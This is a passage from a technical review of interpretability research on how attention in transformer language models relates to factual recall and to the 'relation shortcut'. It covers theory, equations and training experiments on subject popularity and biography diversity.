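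The correlation between attention weights and gradients may be low partly because each position mixes information from several words. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before the attention layer, the correlation rose to about 0.65 on both tasks, so attention weights were a better guide to which words mattered.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the correlation results but objected to the experiment with alternative weights. A trained model computes its weights from the text, but Jain and Wallace had replaced those weights with others chosen separately for each example, without showing that any trained model would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that several explanations of one prediction can be valid, so finding a second set of weights does not rule out the first as an explanation.

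In their own tests, they first forced the attention to be uniform. On a news classification task, the model's F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, barely changed (0.964 against 0.960). They concluded that such tasks could not settle the question, because the model did not need attention to solve them. Next they trained models to reach similar predictions with different attention, and tested whether the resulting weights helped a simple network that saw each word in isolation. In identifying diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the original weights, 0.503 with the alternative ones and 0.404 with uniform ones. The alternative weights also did worse than the original ones on two of the three other tasks, and about equally well on the third. The learned weights therefore contained information about which words mattered.

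*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) argues that researchers who want to know which input words were responsible for a prediction should use methods designed for that purpose, such as gradients, and that those who prefer attention should explain why.

*Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) points out that most of this debate concerned classifiers, not models that predict the next word. Newer results for language models are mixed. *ICE* (2026) scored explanations that pick out the words with the most attention, where a score below 50% means the explanation is actively misleading. On film reviews, these explanations scored 94.9% for a Qwen model and 44.0% for GPT-2. The explanations that agreed best with human judgement were no more accurate about the model than the others.

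A test in *Do Syntax Heads Influence Model Behavior?* (Timkey and Linzen, 2026) comes closer to factual recall. GPT-2 small has four heads that regularly attend from a verb to its grammatical subject. In sentences such as "The flower by the bed is", Timkey and Linzen forced these heads to attend only to "bed". They scored the model's next word from 0, as if the sentence were about the bed, to 1, as if it were about the flower. The score fell from 0.94 to 0.72, so the model still mostly treated the flower as the subject. The intervention changed only four of the model's 144 heads, and the others may have supplied the same information. But someone who had seen only the attention pattern would probably have expected a larger effect.

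In other cases, attention determines the answer. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a text that mentions Aunt Sally and ends with the word "Aunt". The model normally continues with "Sally". The researchers divided the attention scores into contributions from pairs of features, which are directions in the residual stream with a recognisable meaning. Several heads attended to "Sally" because a feature there marked it as the name of an aunt or uncle. When the researchers removed this feature from the keys of those heads, the model stopped copying "Sally" and predicted other common names for aunts.

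That result looks much like the relation shortcut, because the model still gave the right kind of answer but not the specific one. However, the name was in the prompt, so the experiment tested copying, not recall from the weights. Producing the effect also required changing roughly 3% to 10% of the heads. Kamath and colleagues suspect that when a few heads stop attending to a token, later heads compensate.

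Attention can be essential to a prediction or nearly irrelevant to it, and the weights alone do not show which. Determining the role of attention in recall requires an intervention such as attention knockout. Researchers have offered attention plots of finetuned models as evidence for the relation shortcut. These plots, like other records of attention weights, can still show where to intervene.

### Attention in correct and incorrect answers

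The subject may get very little attention on average, as in GPT2-XL, a 48-layer model common in research on recall. For short factual prompts, the last position spreads its attention fairly evenly in about the first eight layers, then attends mostly to the first token until the very end of the network. In the later layers, the subject of a factual prompt gets slightly more attention on average than a key word in a memorised phrase such as "From Wikipedia, the free encyclopedia", but the difference is visible only on a logarithmic scale. It is much clearer in some individual heads.

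If the relation shortcut causes errors, attention to the subject should be lower when the model is wrong. Yuksekgonul and colleagues found such a pattern in *Attention Satisfies* (2023). They treated a question as a set of constraints on the answer. In a simple factual question, the main constraint is the subject. They tested Llama 2 models with 7 to 70 billion parameters on more than 40,000 prompts, and found that answers were more accurate when the models attended more to the constraint's tokens. They then trained a simple classifier to predict errors from the attention pattern.

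Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, dispute what this attention indicates. A model may say that Barack Obama studied in Chicago, which they count as correct, or that he was born there, which is wrong. Both answers could come from the same strong association between Obama and Chicago, in which case the model uses the subject as much for the wrong answer as for the correct one.

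To test this, they had Llama 3 8B complete 12,293 factual prompts and divided its errors into two groups. For each error, they blocked attention to the subject's tokens and measured how much the next-token probabilities changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated", meaning it relied on associations with the subject, and they called the rest "unassociated". The model gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated errors.

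In the middle layers, the subject's contribution, measured with the norm formula above, was about as large for associated errors as for correct answers, but consistently smaller for unassociated errors. A classifier that used attention weights from the last position to the subject scored 0.92 at distinguishing correct answers from unassociated errors, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It scored only 0.58 at distinguishing correct answers from associated errors. For a Mistral model, the scores were 0.87 and 0.58.

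Cheang and colleagues acknowledge that these attention results are partly circular, because they had sorted the errors by the effect of blocking attention. Other measurements give more independent support. Disrupting the subject's vectors also strongly affected both correct answers and associated errors, and had a weaker effect on unassociated errors. The subject's vectors were about equally long for correct answers and associated errors, but around 5% shorter in the middle layers for unassociated errors.

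*Attention Satisfies* and the reply are compatible. If most errors involve little use of the subject, low attention to the subject will predict errors overall but miss those that come from a wrong association. An error like placing Obama's birth in Chicago looks like what Elazar and colleagues, in their work on BERT, called a subject-object shortcut. This is close to the opposite of the relation shortcut, since the model uses the subject but gives too little weight to the relation.

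The unassociated errors, which made up 84% of all errors, are more likely to come from the relation shortcut. In these cases, the model spread its probabilities over more possible answers. Its internal vectors at the last position also remained more alike across subjects, presumably because they mainly reflected the wording that the prompts shared. We would expect these results if the relation determined the kind of answer and the subject added little.

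The 84% figure probably overestimates how often the model neglects the subject. An error counted as unassociated even if it depended on the subject only slightly less than the average correct answer did, and many correct answers must also have fallen below that average. Cheang and colleagues also did not report whether the wrong answers were common objects for the relation. A broad spread of probabilities could just as well produce a different unlikely city for each person.

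More attention to the relevant words does not always go with better answers, either, because the model may be using those words for the wrong task. Nguyen and Salim told ten models that the user believed some claim, and asked whether the user believed it. The correct answer was always yes, but the models often answered no when the claim was false, apparently because they judged whether the claim was true instead. For false claims, all ten gave the claim more attention when they answered wrongly, and the difference was statistically significant in nine. Reducing this attention raised accuracy on false claims from 59% to 71% in Llama 3.1 8B, but had smaller, mixed or no effects in the other models.

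The main uncertainty is whether low attention to the subject causes errors or results from the model's lack of knowledge. Unassociated errors made up 94% of the answers about subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with 34% for those with the most. The model may have stored little about these less-viewed subjects.

Missing knowledge could also lower the attention weight. A head's weight on "Poland" depends on how well its query matches the key there, and the model computes that key from what earlier layers have added to Poland's vector. In the Aunt Sally experiment, the heads attended to the name because earlier processing had marked it as an aunt's. If a head that transfers capitals responds to a similar sign that a capital is available, it will give little weight to a country whose capital the model never learned. To support the relation shortcut in the stronger form that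 worried Ghosal and colleagues, a study would therefore have to find low attention to subjects whose facts the model has stored.

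## Theory: why training can move attention from the subject to the relation

Low attention to "Poland" could mean the model never learned the capital, or that it learned the capital but passes on too little of that information. In a transformer with a single attention layer, these cases are easy to tell apart because one matrix stores the facts and another sets the attention. Ghosal and colleagues used such a model to prove that attention can hide a stored fact, and that certain training examples push attention toward hiding it. Wang and colleagues, who study how models learn new facts without losing old ones, derived a different rule for which words gain attention.

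### A one-layer model of recall

Ghosal and colleagues analyse a model that takes two tokens, a subject and a relation, and predicts a one-token answer. During pretraining, the main round of training, the relation is a token $r$. Finetuning replaces $r$ with a new token $p_r$, which represents the change from plain statements to questions. Since $p_r$ never occurred in pretraining, it doesn't favour any answer at first, and the model depends on what it has stored about the subject.

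Each token $t$ has a fixed vector $\phi(t)$ that is orthogonal to all the others, so nothing the model learns about Poland spills over to Japan. Training changes only two matrices. The value matrix $W_V$ stores how much each token supports each possible answer, and the key-query matrix $W_{KQ}$ determines the attention weights. If the last position gives the subject a weight of $\alpha$, the logits are

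$$z = \alpha\, W_V\phi(s) + (1-\alpha)\, W_V\phi(p_r)$$

and a softmax turns them into probabilities.

This simple sum is enough to recall many facts. Suppose "Poland" supports "Warsaw", "złoty" and "Polish", while the relation supports "Warsaw", "Paris" and "Tokyo", all equally. With equal attention to both tokens, "Warsaw" gets the most support because it is the only answer that both support. As in the attention heads that Chughtai and colleagues examined, support for capitals in general is a normal part of recall.

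### Fact salience and the attention threshold

Ghosal and colleagues define the salience of a fact $(s, r, a)$ as

$$S(s,r,a) = \phi(a)^\top W_V\,\phi(s)$$

A fact's salience is a single entry of the value matrix, which measures how strongly the subject supports the right answer. The relation matters only because it determines which answer is right. The definition does not include attention, so a fact can have high salience even if the model never gives the right answer.

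Their first theorem starts with a value matrix that gives the right answer to every question when attention is equal. They prove that, with the same value matrix, some choice of $W_{KQ}$ makes the model get some questions wrong. They call the cause attention imbalance, which means too much weight on the relation and too little on the subject.

Let $d$ be the amount by which the relation token supports its favourite answer more than the right one. The right answer cannot win if

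$$\alpha S \le (1-\alpha)\, d, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \alpha \le \frac{d}{S+d}$$

The main text of the paper gives the condition as $\alpha \le d/S$, omitting the factor $1-\alpha$ that appears in the appendix proof. The threshold falls as salience rises, so the model can still recall a well-stored fact with less attention to the subject.

For example, suppose "Poland" gives "Warsaw" a support of 4, and "Burkina Faso" gives "Ouagadougou" a support of 1. The relation token gives "Paris" a support of 2 and gives no support to either right answer. The right answer then wins only if $\alpha > 2/(S+2)$, so $\alpha$ must exceed 1/3 for Poland and 2/3 for Burkina Faso.

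| Weight on the subject | Logit of "Warsaw" | Logit of "Ouagadougou" | Logit of "Paris" | Answer for Poland | Answer for Burkina Faso |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 3.00 | 0.75 | 0.50 | Warsaw | Ouagadougou |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | Warsaw | Paris |
| 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 1.50 | Paris | Paris |

At a weight of 0.25, the model answers "Paris" for Poland, although the value matrix still contains a support of 4 for "Warsaw". The theorem does not apply to Burkina Faso because it covers only facts that the model recalls at equal attention. The model stores the Burkina Faso fact so weakly that it can recall it only by attending more to the subject than to the relation.

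The relation can also support the correct answer. If it gave "Ouagadougou" a support of 1, $d$ would fall from 2 to 1 and the threshold for Burkina Faso would fall from 2/3 to 1/2. No amount of imbalance can make the model get the capital of France wrong, because "Paris" is the answer the relation supports most.

The theorem shows only that a harmful $W_{KQ}$ exists. Whether training would ever produce one depends on the gradient.

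### How one example changes attention for every subject

Let $u_s$ and $u_p$ be the attention scores of the subject and relation tokens before the softmax. With only two tokens, $\alpha = 1/(1+e^{u_p-u_s})$. Let $f$ be the vector of probabilities the model currently gives to the possible answers. Training with the usual loss $L$, the negative logarithm of the right answer's probability, pushes the logits in the direction $\phi(a) - f$, which raises the right answer's logit and lowers every other answer's logit in proportion to its probability.

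Increasing $\alpha$ changes the logits by $W_V\phi(s) - W_V\phi(p_r)$ per unit, so the chain rule gives

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_s} = \alpha(1-\alpha)\,(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}), \qquad -\frac{\partial L}{\partial u_p} = -\alpha(1-\alpha)\,(s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}})$$

where

$$s_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(s), \qquad p_{\text{rel}} = (\phi(a)-f)^\top W_V\phi(p_r)$$

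Ghosal and colleagues define a token's relevance as its support for the right answer minus its average support for all answers, with each answer weighted by its current probability. Training moves attention to the subject token or the relation token, whichever is more relevant.

Salience enters through $s_{\text{rel}}$. In one example, questions about people's occupations have 100 possible answers, and the subject and relation tokens receive equal attention. The relation token gives "actor" a support of 2, and each person's name supports only that person's occupation.

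| Training example | Salience | Subject relevance | Relation relevance | Attention to the subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A famous actor | 4 | 3.3 | 1.7 | Rises |
| An obscure actor | 1 | 1.0 | 1.9 | Falls |
| An obscure dentist | 1 | 1.0 | −0.1 | Rises |

Ghosal and colleagues say in summary that finetuning on less salient facts worsens the imbalance. In the example with the dentist, low salience does this only when the relation token already favours the right answer. An obscure person with an unusual occupation has the opposite effect, because following the relation would give the wrong answer. A subject can also lose relevance by strongly supporting something other than the right answer, as "Poland" does if it mainly supports "złoty".

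Before finetuning, the new relation token $p_r$ is not linked more strongly to one answer than to another. If a thousand training examples, each about a different actor, have the answer "actor", each pass through them strengthens the link from $p_r$ to "actor" a thousand times, but the link from any one actor's name only once. A famous actor's link is already strong from pretraining, but an obscure actor's link starts weak, and the link from $p_r$ soon becomes stronger.

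An update to the score $u_p$ affects every prompt with that relation, whereas $u_s$ belongs to one subject. When an example about an obscure actor raises $u_p$, it lowers the weight on every other person in questions about occupations. Ghosal and colleagues prove in their second theorem that the sign of $s_{\text{rel}} - p_{\text{rel}}$ on the training example determines whether attention to all subjects with that relation rises or falls.

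Suppose that many small updates from finetuning on other countries raise the relation's score by 1 in total. For Poland, which was not among the training examples, $\alpha$ falls from 0.5 to $1/(1+e)$, or about 0.27. That is below the threshold of 1/3, so the model now answers "Paris" even though no update changed the link from Poland to Warsaw. Examples about well-known subjects lower the relation's score again, and all subjects share that score. The theory therefore predicts that the model will recall obscure facts better after finetuning on well-known subjects than after finetuning on other obscure ones.

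Researchers cannot read salience from a single matrix entry in a large model, so they need a substitute to test the theory. A third theorem supports using a fact's popularity. If a subject and relation appear together $n$ times in one pass through the pretraining text, the fact's salience is at least $c\,\epsilon\,n$, where $\epsilon$ is the learning rate and $c$ is a positive constant. The proof assumes that the weights stay within fixed bounds and that the subject does not appear too often with other relations. This lower bound guarantees that frequent facts have some salience, but it does not rule out high salience for rare ones.

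### Attention that depends on what a word predicts

*Scan and Snap* (2023), an earlier analysis of one-layer transformers, found that attention builds up on distinctive tokens that often occur with the token from which the model makes its prediction. Wang and colleagues develop a similar idea for facts. Their prompts contain several tokens for the subject, several for the relation, and a final word such as "was", from which the model predicts the object.

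They drop the softmax from the attention layer, a simplification called linear attention. Token $s$, which can now belong to either the subject or the relation, has an attention score $z_s$ and gives object $o$ a support of $y_{o,s}$. The logit of $o$ is the sum of $z_s y_{o,s}$ over the tokens in the prompt. For a token that occurs once, training changes the two quantities at the rates

$$\dot y_{o,s} = \eta_Y\, z_s\, g_o, \qquad \dot z_s = \eta_Z \sum_o g_o\, y_{o,s}$$

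where $\eta_Y$ and $\eta_Z$ are learning rates and $g_o$ is the prediction error: 1 minus the predicted probability for the right object, and minus the predicted probability for any other. The sum on the right is the same relevance that appears in the work of Ghosal and colleagues. Here, though, a token gains attention whenever its own relevance is positive, without having to beat another token.

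Multiplying the first equation by $y_{o,s}/\eta_Y$ and summing over objects gives the same result as multiplying the second by $z_s/\eta_Z$. It follows that

$$\frac{z_s^2}{\eta_Z} - \sum_o \frac{y_{o,s}^2}{\eta_Y} = \text{constant}$$

throughout training. This is the version in the proof. The theorem in the main text also squares the learning rates, which is correct only if they are equal. If all the weights start near zero, the constant is negligible, and a token's attention stays proportional to the length of its vector of supports. A token that learns strong preferences among the objects gains attention, and one that learns none does not.

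To link this to the training text, Wang and colleagues estimate where the supports settle and substitute the result into the law. Attention then grows with

$$\Big(\sum_o \big[\ln \Pr(s\mid o) + \tfrac{1}{L}\ln \Pr(o)\big]^2\Big)^{1/4}$$

where $\Pr(s\mid o)$ is the probability of the token given the object and $L$ is the length of the prompt. They define a token's diversity index as a constant minus a multiple of this quantity, so a high index means low attention. The intended meaning is that a word seen with many different objects, such as "the", has a high index. A relation word should likewise lose attention as it appears with more objects.

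Their explanation of the formula mistakenly attributes the high index of "the" to $\ln \Pr(s\mid o)$ being negative with a large absolute value. The formula squares that logarithm, so a large absolute value would give "the" a low index and a lot of attention. Tokens with few associated objects have logarithms with large absolute values, because they almost never occur with most objects.

Correcting the explanation leaves a second problem, which a small example makes visible. Take four equally common objects and ignore the term with $L$.

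| Token | Probability given each of the four objects | Attention by the formula | After subtracting the token's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common, equally likely with all | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Tied to one object | 0.5, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.5 | 2.3 |
| Rare, equally likely with all | 0.001, 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 | 3.7 | 0 |

The formula ranks the common token last, as intended, but gives the most attention to a rare token that carries no information about the object, because it partly measures rarity instead of diversity.

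The training equations suggest a way to repair the formula. The errors $g_o$ sum to zero over all possible objects, so training never changes a token's total support, which starts near zero. The logarithms in the formula do not sum to zero, but subtracting their average for each token, as in the last column, makes them do so. Only the token tied to one object then attracts attention, which makes the paper's conclusion more plausible than its formula.

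If each person in the training text has only one biography, each way of stating a birthplace appears with relatively few places. Adding differently worded biographies of each person makes each wording appear with more places, so the model should attend less to the wording and more to the names.

### A temporary preference for the relation

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, had already proved the same conservation law for equal learning rates and used it to show when their model learns from each kind of token. Their model also has one layer and linear attention, and it must find the subject and relation among irrelevant tokens.

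When the weights are close to zero, each token's attention score grows at a rate limited by how often the token occurs. With 200 countries and five relations, all equally common, each relation appears in one of every five examples and each country in one of every 200. Nichani and colleagues prove that if subjects sufficiently outnumber relations, training passes through a stage in which the model predicts almost exactly the distribution of answers for the relation, whatever the subject. They call this stage hallucination. If asked for the capital of France, the model would name a random country's capital.

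The proof requires $|\mathcal{S}| \ge 8\,|\mathcal{R}|\sqrt{2D}$, where $|\mathcal{S}|$ and $|\mathcal{R}|$ are the numbers of subjects and relations and $D$ is the largest number of answers that any relation has. It also requires enough different irrelevant tokens. Five relations with at most eight answers each require 160 subjects, so 200 countries are enough. If one of the relations has 200 different capitals as answers, 800 subjects are required. The stage might still occur with fewer subjects, but the proof doesn't guarantee it.

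In this theory the preference for the relation is temporary. Nichani and colleagues also prove that the error approaches zero with further training, which requires the model to use the subject. Their proof that the early stage occurs assumes that all subjects are equally common, but the limit on growth applies to each subject separately. A country that appears a tenth as often could need ten times as much training before its name has any effect. When training ends, a model could recall facts about common subjects but still answer from the relation for rare ones.

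The conservation law also helps resolve an inconsistency in Wang and colleagues. They argue that a relation's wording receives less attention because it is diverse, but elsewhere they explain a plateau in training by saying that this wording receives more attention because it is less diverse. Frequency resolves the conflict. Because the relation's words occur often, their supports grow first and attract attention early. The subject's supports grow later and can eventually become stronger.

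### Where the theories disagree

In both theories, the relation shortcut depends on the training data and is not built into the transformer architecture. Both also imply that training on a relation whose answer is nearly always the same risks producing the shortcut. In Ghosal and colleagues' theory, such training associates the relation token with one answer so strongly that it can outweigh weakly stored subjects. In Wang and colleagues' theory, it ties the relation's words to a single object, so the model attends to those words more.

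The two explanations differ on whether the fame of the subjects matters. In one experiment, Ghosal and colleagues finetuned one copy of a model on famous actors and another on equally many obscure actors, with the same questions and the same answer. The diversity index of the relation's words is identical in the two sets, so on its own it predicts no difference in how much attention those words get. Ghosal and colleagues predict that finetuning on the obscure actors will reduce attention to everyone's name, including the names of people in neither set.

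In the finetuning theory, the model stored the fact in pretraining and finetuning later moved attention away from the subject, so restoring that attention would bring the answer back. But in the early stage that Nichani and colleagues describe, the model has not yet learned the link between subject and answer, so more attention to the subject would help little.

### What the simplifications leave in doubt

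In a deeper network, information about the subject can reach the last position by other routes, so a low attention weight on the subject in one layer does not necessarily block it. Depth also weakens the argument that one update affects every subject. Ghosal and colleagues note that this argument holds when the final token is not specific to the subject. But by the upper layers, the state at the last position may already contain information about the subject, so the query for Poland can differ from the query for Japan. The argument may still apply roughly, since Agarwal found that the relation controls the last position for many layers before the subject does.

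With a single head, the subject and the relation must share one unit of attention. In a network with many heads, one head can add support for capitals in general while another attends to the subject, and neither takes weight from the other. Two-token prompts also exaggerate the competition, because any weight the subject loses must go to the relation, whereas in a real prompt it could go to an attention sink. With a sink, the right answer loses if the subject's weight divided by the relation's is at most $d/S$, so a sink that takes the same proportion from both does not change whether the right answer loses.

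Most names have several tokens, and a fact about John Smith isn't the sum of a fact about "John" and a fact about "Smith". Wang and colleagues allow several tokens per subject, but each token supports objects separately, and they acknowledge that their theory does not explain how tokens combine into a concept. Without such a combination, no single matrix entry corresponds to the salience of a fact about John Smith.

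Leaving out the MLP causes a similar problem, because adding the subject's support for an answer to the relation's cannot represent every set of facts. Suppose that Anna was born in Paris and died in Warsaw, while Jan was born in Warsaw and died in Paris. If attention to the subject and relation is equal, no value matrix gets all four answers right, because adding the four required inequalities gives a contradiction. Ghosal and colleagues overlook such cases in their proof that their model can memorise any set of facts. Nichani and colleagues avoid them by assuming that no two relations share an answer.

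An MLP can respond to a particular combination of subject and relation. In one construction by Nichani and colleagues, attention adds the two tokens' vectors, and the MLP maps the sum to the answer. The value matrix then contains no link from Poland to Warsaw, so salience as defined above would be zero even though the model recalls the fact perfectly. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes another construction, in which each subject's vector encodes all its answers and the MLP selects one. This is impossible in a model with fixed, orthogonal vectors.

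Linear attention mainly affects the second theory. Without a softmax, the weights need not sum to 1, so more attention to the relation does not directly reduce attention to the subject. Wang and colleagues offer a similar law for exponential scores, but it also omits the division by the total that makes tokens compete for attention. In experiments with a small softmax language model, *On Parameter Symmetries and Conservation Laws in Gradient Flow* (2026) tracked conserved quantities that pair queries with keys and values with outputs. None links a token's attention to its supports as the second theory requires.

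Both theories also merge the query and key matrices into one matrix, and the value and output matrices into another. Merging them can change what the model learns. *Generalization or Hallucination?* (2025) analyses another one-layer model with linear attention and shows that its ability to connect new facts with their implications depends on training the matrices separately.

The conservation law requires plain gradient descent with infinitely small steps. *Abide by the Law and Follow the Flow* (2023) points out that finite steps break exact conservation. Adam, which is used to train most language models, also rescales each weight's update. *Transformative or Conservative?* (2025) found numerical signs that laws of this kind disappear under Adam, except when each matrix is a single number. Wang and colleagues trained their multi-layer models with a variant of Adam, so the attention patterns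 in those models don't confirm the conservation law even if they match the theory's prediction.

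## Training experiments that shift attention

The theories do not show whether ordinary training ever shifts attention enough to matter. Training experiments can help because the experimenter chooses the training data. Ghosal and colleagues finetuned models on questions that differed only in how well known their subjects were. Other researchers trained models on text about invented people, so they knew exactly which facts and wordings each model's training data contained.

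### Famous and obscure subjects

Ghosal and colleagues first ran a simulation in which each subject, relation and answer was a single token, as in their theory. Some subjects appeared far more often in pretraining than others. The researchers then finetuned the model on questions about either the most common or the least common subjects. Accuracy was about 10% higher after finetuning on the most common subjects, even though the model had seen all the test facts and could complete them in their original format. The gap grew when subject frequencies were more unequal and shrank with longer pretraining. Both results suggest that the gap depends on how strongly the model has stored each fact.

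They also ran a version of the experiment with the one-layer model from their proofs. During finetuning, attention to the relation rose towards 1, attention to the subject fell towards 0, and accuracy dropped steeply. With only one layer, the lost attention to the subject does explain the errors.

For real language models, they used PopQA, a question set that gives each subject a popularity score based on Wikipedia. They kept only the questions with the most common answer for each of three relations: country (the USA), sport (soccer) and occupation (actor). Then they finetuned one copy of a model on the more popular half of these questions and another copy on the less popular half. The actors included Vanessa Angel (score 157,667) in the more popular half and Edwin Wallock (score 68) in the less popular half.

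The test questions covered the same relations but had different answers than the training sets, so a model that answered "actor" for every name would get every question about occupations wrong. Accuracy was 44.5% after training on the popular set and 37.4% after training on the obscure set. Since both sets had the same relations and answers, the diversity of the answers can't explain the difference.

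The two models did about equally well on the most popular fifth of the test subjects, and the gap between them widened as the test included less popular ones. The theory predicts this pattern, because recalling a weakly stored fact requires more attention to the subject. If training on the popular set had only prepared the model for similar subjects, it should have helped most with popular ones.

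However, the model scored only 20.1% without any finetuning, so even finetuning on the obscure set nearly doubled its accuracy. Training on just three answers, about subjects it hardly knew, did not make the model ignore the subject in general. At most, the model relied on the subject less than it could have. Ghosal and colleagues reported accuracy but not the wrong answers. If the relation shortcut caused the extra errors, many of them should have been "USA", "soccer" or "actor".

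### What the attention plot leaves open

Ghosal and colleagues compared attention in the two finetuned versions of Llama-7B. For each test question, they took the largest attention weight from the last position to any subject token and averaged it over the heads in each layer. After the first few layers, the version finetuned on obscure subjects attended clearly less to the subject. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, and this result is the best-known evidence that the relation shortcut involves attention in a full-sized model.

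The plot does not show that the lower attention caused the errors. Finetuning may also have changed what the heads transfer from the subject, or how later layers use it, and the drop in attention could be a side effect. The curves are averages over the whole test set, so they don't show whether attention was lower on the questions the model got wrong. They also show only attention to the subject, so the weight it lost may have gone to an attention sink.

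An experimenter could separate these possibilities by running the model finetuned on obscure subjects with the other model's attention weights. If accuracy rose from 37.4% to nearly 44.5%, attention would explain most of the gap, and if it stayed the same, something else would. Ghosal and colleagues did not run this experiment. They mention a competing explanation from Gekhman and colleagues, who also found that finetuning on unfamiliar facts harms accuracy but attributed this to overfitting.

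### One biography or five

Wang and colleagues tested the effect of wording by inventing 120,000 people, each with a birthday, birthplace, university, major and employer. They used 100,000 of them for pretraining and kept the rest for experiments on learning new facts later. For each attribute they wrote 100 sentence templates, some of them very indirect. In one template for the university, a professor there mentored the person for four years.

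Some models were trained on one biography of each person, and others on five that used different templates. The test used three further biographies of the same people. Given the name and the template, the model had to supply the attribute.

| Model | Biographies per person | First token right, training texts | First token right, new texts | Whole answer right, training texts | Whole answer right, new texts |
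|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1 | 95.8% | 15.4% | 8.9% | 2.7% |
| Pythia-160M | 5 | 95.4% | 94.7% | 81.9% | 81.3% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 96.2% | 13.8% | 51.4% | 2.9% |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 5 | 95.8% | 95.1% | 83.9% | 83.4% |

The effect is very large. Models did almost as well when the number of biographies varied randomly around an average of five instead of being exactly five. The last columns show that Pythia's first-token score overstates what it learned from single biographies. The model usually began the answer correctly but completed it correctly only 9% of the time, even on texts it had trained on.

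Wang and colleagues explain the improvement with their diversity theory, in which extra biographies shift attention from the template to the name. In their plot of attention for one example person, averaged over layers, the models trained on several biographies attended more to the name.

The size of the data set makes this explanation doubtful. With 100,000 people and 100 templates per attribute, about 1,000 people share each template even if everyone has only one biography. Each template should therefore already appear with most of the available universities or majors, so more biographies per person would add little diversity.

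For the same reason, the single-biography models can't have answered from the template alone. A template shared by 1,000 people with different universities does not identify anyone's university, yet these models got the first token right about 96% of the time on their training texts. They must have used the name or another distinctive feature of the text, such as its combination of templates. Their failure on new texts therefore looks more like memorised wording (the "exact match" effect that Elazar and colleagues measured in BERT) than the relation shortcut.

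Wang and colleagues tested the diversity theory more directly in single-layer models. As the theory predicts, a token's attention score had a strong negative correlation with its diversity index, below −0.8 with both linear and softmax attention. But the index partly measures how rare a token is, so the correlation may reflect frequency as well as diversity. Wang and colleagues did not report such correlations for Pythia or Qwen, where they relied on the accuracy results and example plots.

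### Attention in the course of training

Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, recorded how attention changes during training. They trained an 8-layer transformer on biographies of 64,000 invented people, assembling a new biography each time a person appeared. Each attribute had 25 templates, and they held back a different five for each person for testing.

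The model learned in three phases. First it quickly learned how common each answer was for each relation. Then its accuracy stayed near zero for a long time, and its predictions were about as good as they could be without any knowledge of individuals. Finally it began to learn facts about particular people. The length of the middle phase, or plateau, was almost proportional to the number of people. A model on the plateau answers from the relation alone, which is the relation shortcut in nearly pure form. Nichani and colleagues had proved that a much simpler model goes through such a stage.

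Wang and colleagues saw a similar plateau in Pythia-160M. They found that the model gave less varied answers to prompts with the same template during the plateau than after full training.

In the first phase, Zucchet and colleagues' model gave little attention to the name when it was about to predict an attribute. Attention to the name then rose throughout the plateau, before the model had learned much about anyone.

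To test whether the attention pattern mattered, the researchers restarted training from the same initial weights but replaced the new model's attention weights with those the first model had at a chosen point in its training. With attention from after the first model's plateau, the new model learned individual facts without a plateau. With attention from step 500 or 1,000, when the first model attended mainly to the template, the new model learned more slowly than with attention from an untrained model.

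Zucchet and colleagues attribute this to how errors pass back through the network. If the last position attends mainly to the template, training corrects what the model has stored about the template's words, and little of the correction reaches the name. So attending to the relation is a symptom of missing knowledge, and it can also delay the learning of that knowledge.

This is stronger evidence than a plot because the experimenters changed the attention and measured the result. But it concerns how fast a model learns, not whether low attention hides facts the model has already stored. Zucchet and colleagues also call the analysis based on their attention measurements purely correlational, and note that it ignores the value vectors and relies on a simplified picture of the network.

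After the plateau, the relation shortcut no longer describes how the model makes predictions. For people absent from the training texts, a model using only the relation would assign probabilities to the possible answers according to how common they are. The trained model did worse than that because it assigned high probability to particular wrong answers.

Their finetuning results also differ from those of Ghosal and colleagues. When they finetuned the model on new people, it forgot much of what it had learned about the original ones within a few hundred steps, but its attention patterns hardly changed. They saw similar forgetting in a small network with no attention layers, which suggests that the new facts had disrupted the old ones stored in the MLPs. A finetuned model can therefore get facts wrong without attending less to the subject.

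The two experiments are not directly comparable, because Ghosal and colleagues used subjects that the model might have seen before, a new question format and only three answers, while Zucchet and colleagues used unknown people, the familiar format and many answers. In another run, Zucchet and colleagues finetuned a model on people who had been rare in its pretraining. Its accuracy on these people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without a sudden drop in accuracy elsewhere. Finetuning on obscure subjects is evidently not always harmful, although this run tested the model on the same people it had just been finetuned on.

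### Choosing which facts to train on

The simplest remedy is to finetune on well-known facts. Ghosal and colleagues tried this on PopQA, without restricting the answers, and on EntityQuestions, a similar set of questions. Finetuning on the popular half of the training data gave higher accuracy than finetuning on the obscure half, by about 6 points on PopQA and 4 points on EntityQuestions. They also used multiple-choice history questions from MMLU, a collection of exam questions. These had no popularity scores, so they sorted the questions by how well the pretrained model already predicted them.

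| Finetuning questions (MMLU history) | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Better-known half | 61.4% | 68.7% |
| Less-known half | 55.6% | 59.4% |
| All | 58.8% | 67.4% |

Training on half the data worked better than training on all of it. The relation shortcut does not obviously explain this for MMLU, where the model answers with a letter from A to D and has no generic answer like "actor" to fall back on. Less familiar training questions therefore probably do harm in other ways too.

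On PopQA and EntityQuestions, finetuning on a random half of the data gave only slightly worse results than finetuning on the popular half. This fits the theory, in which well-known examples counteract the effect of obscure ones. It also means finetuning on ordinary data, which mixes the two, may already avoid most of the damage.

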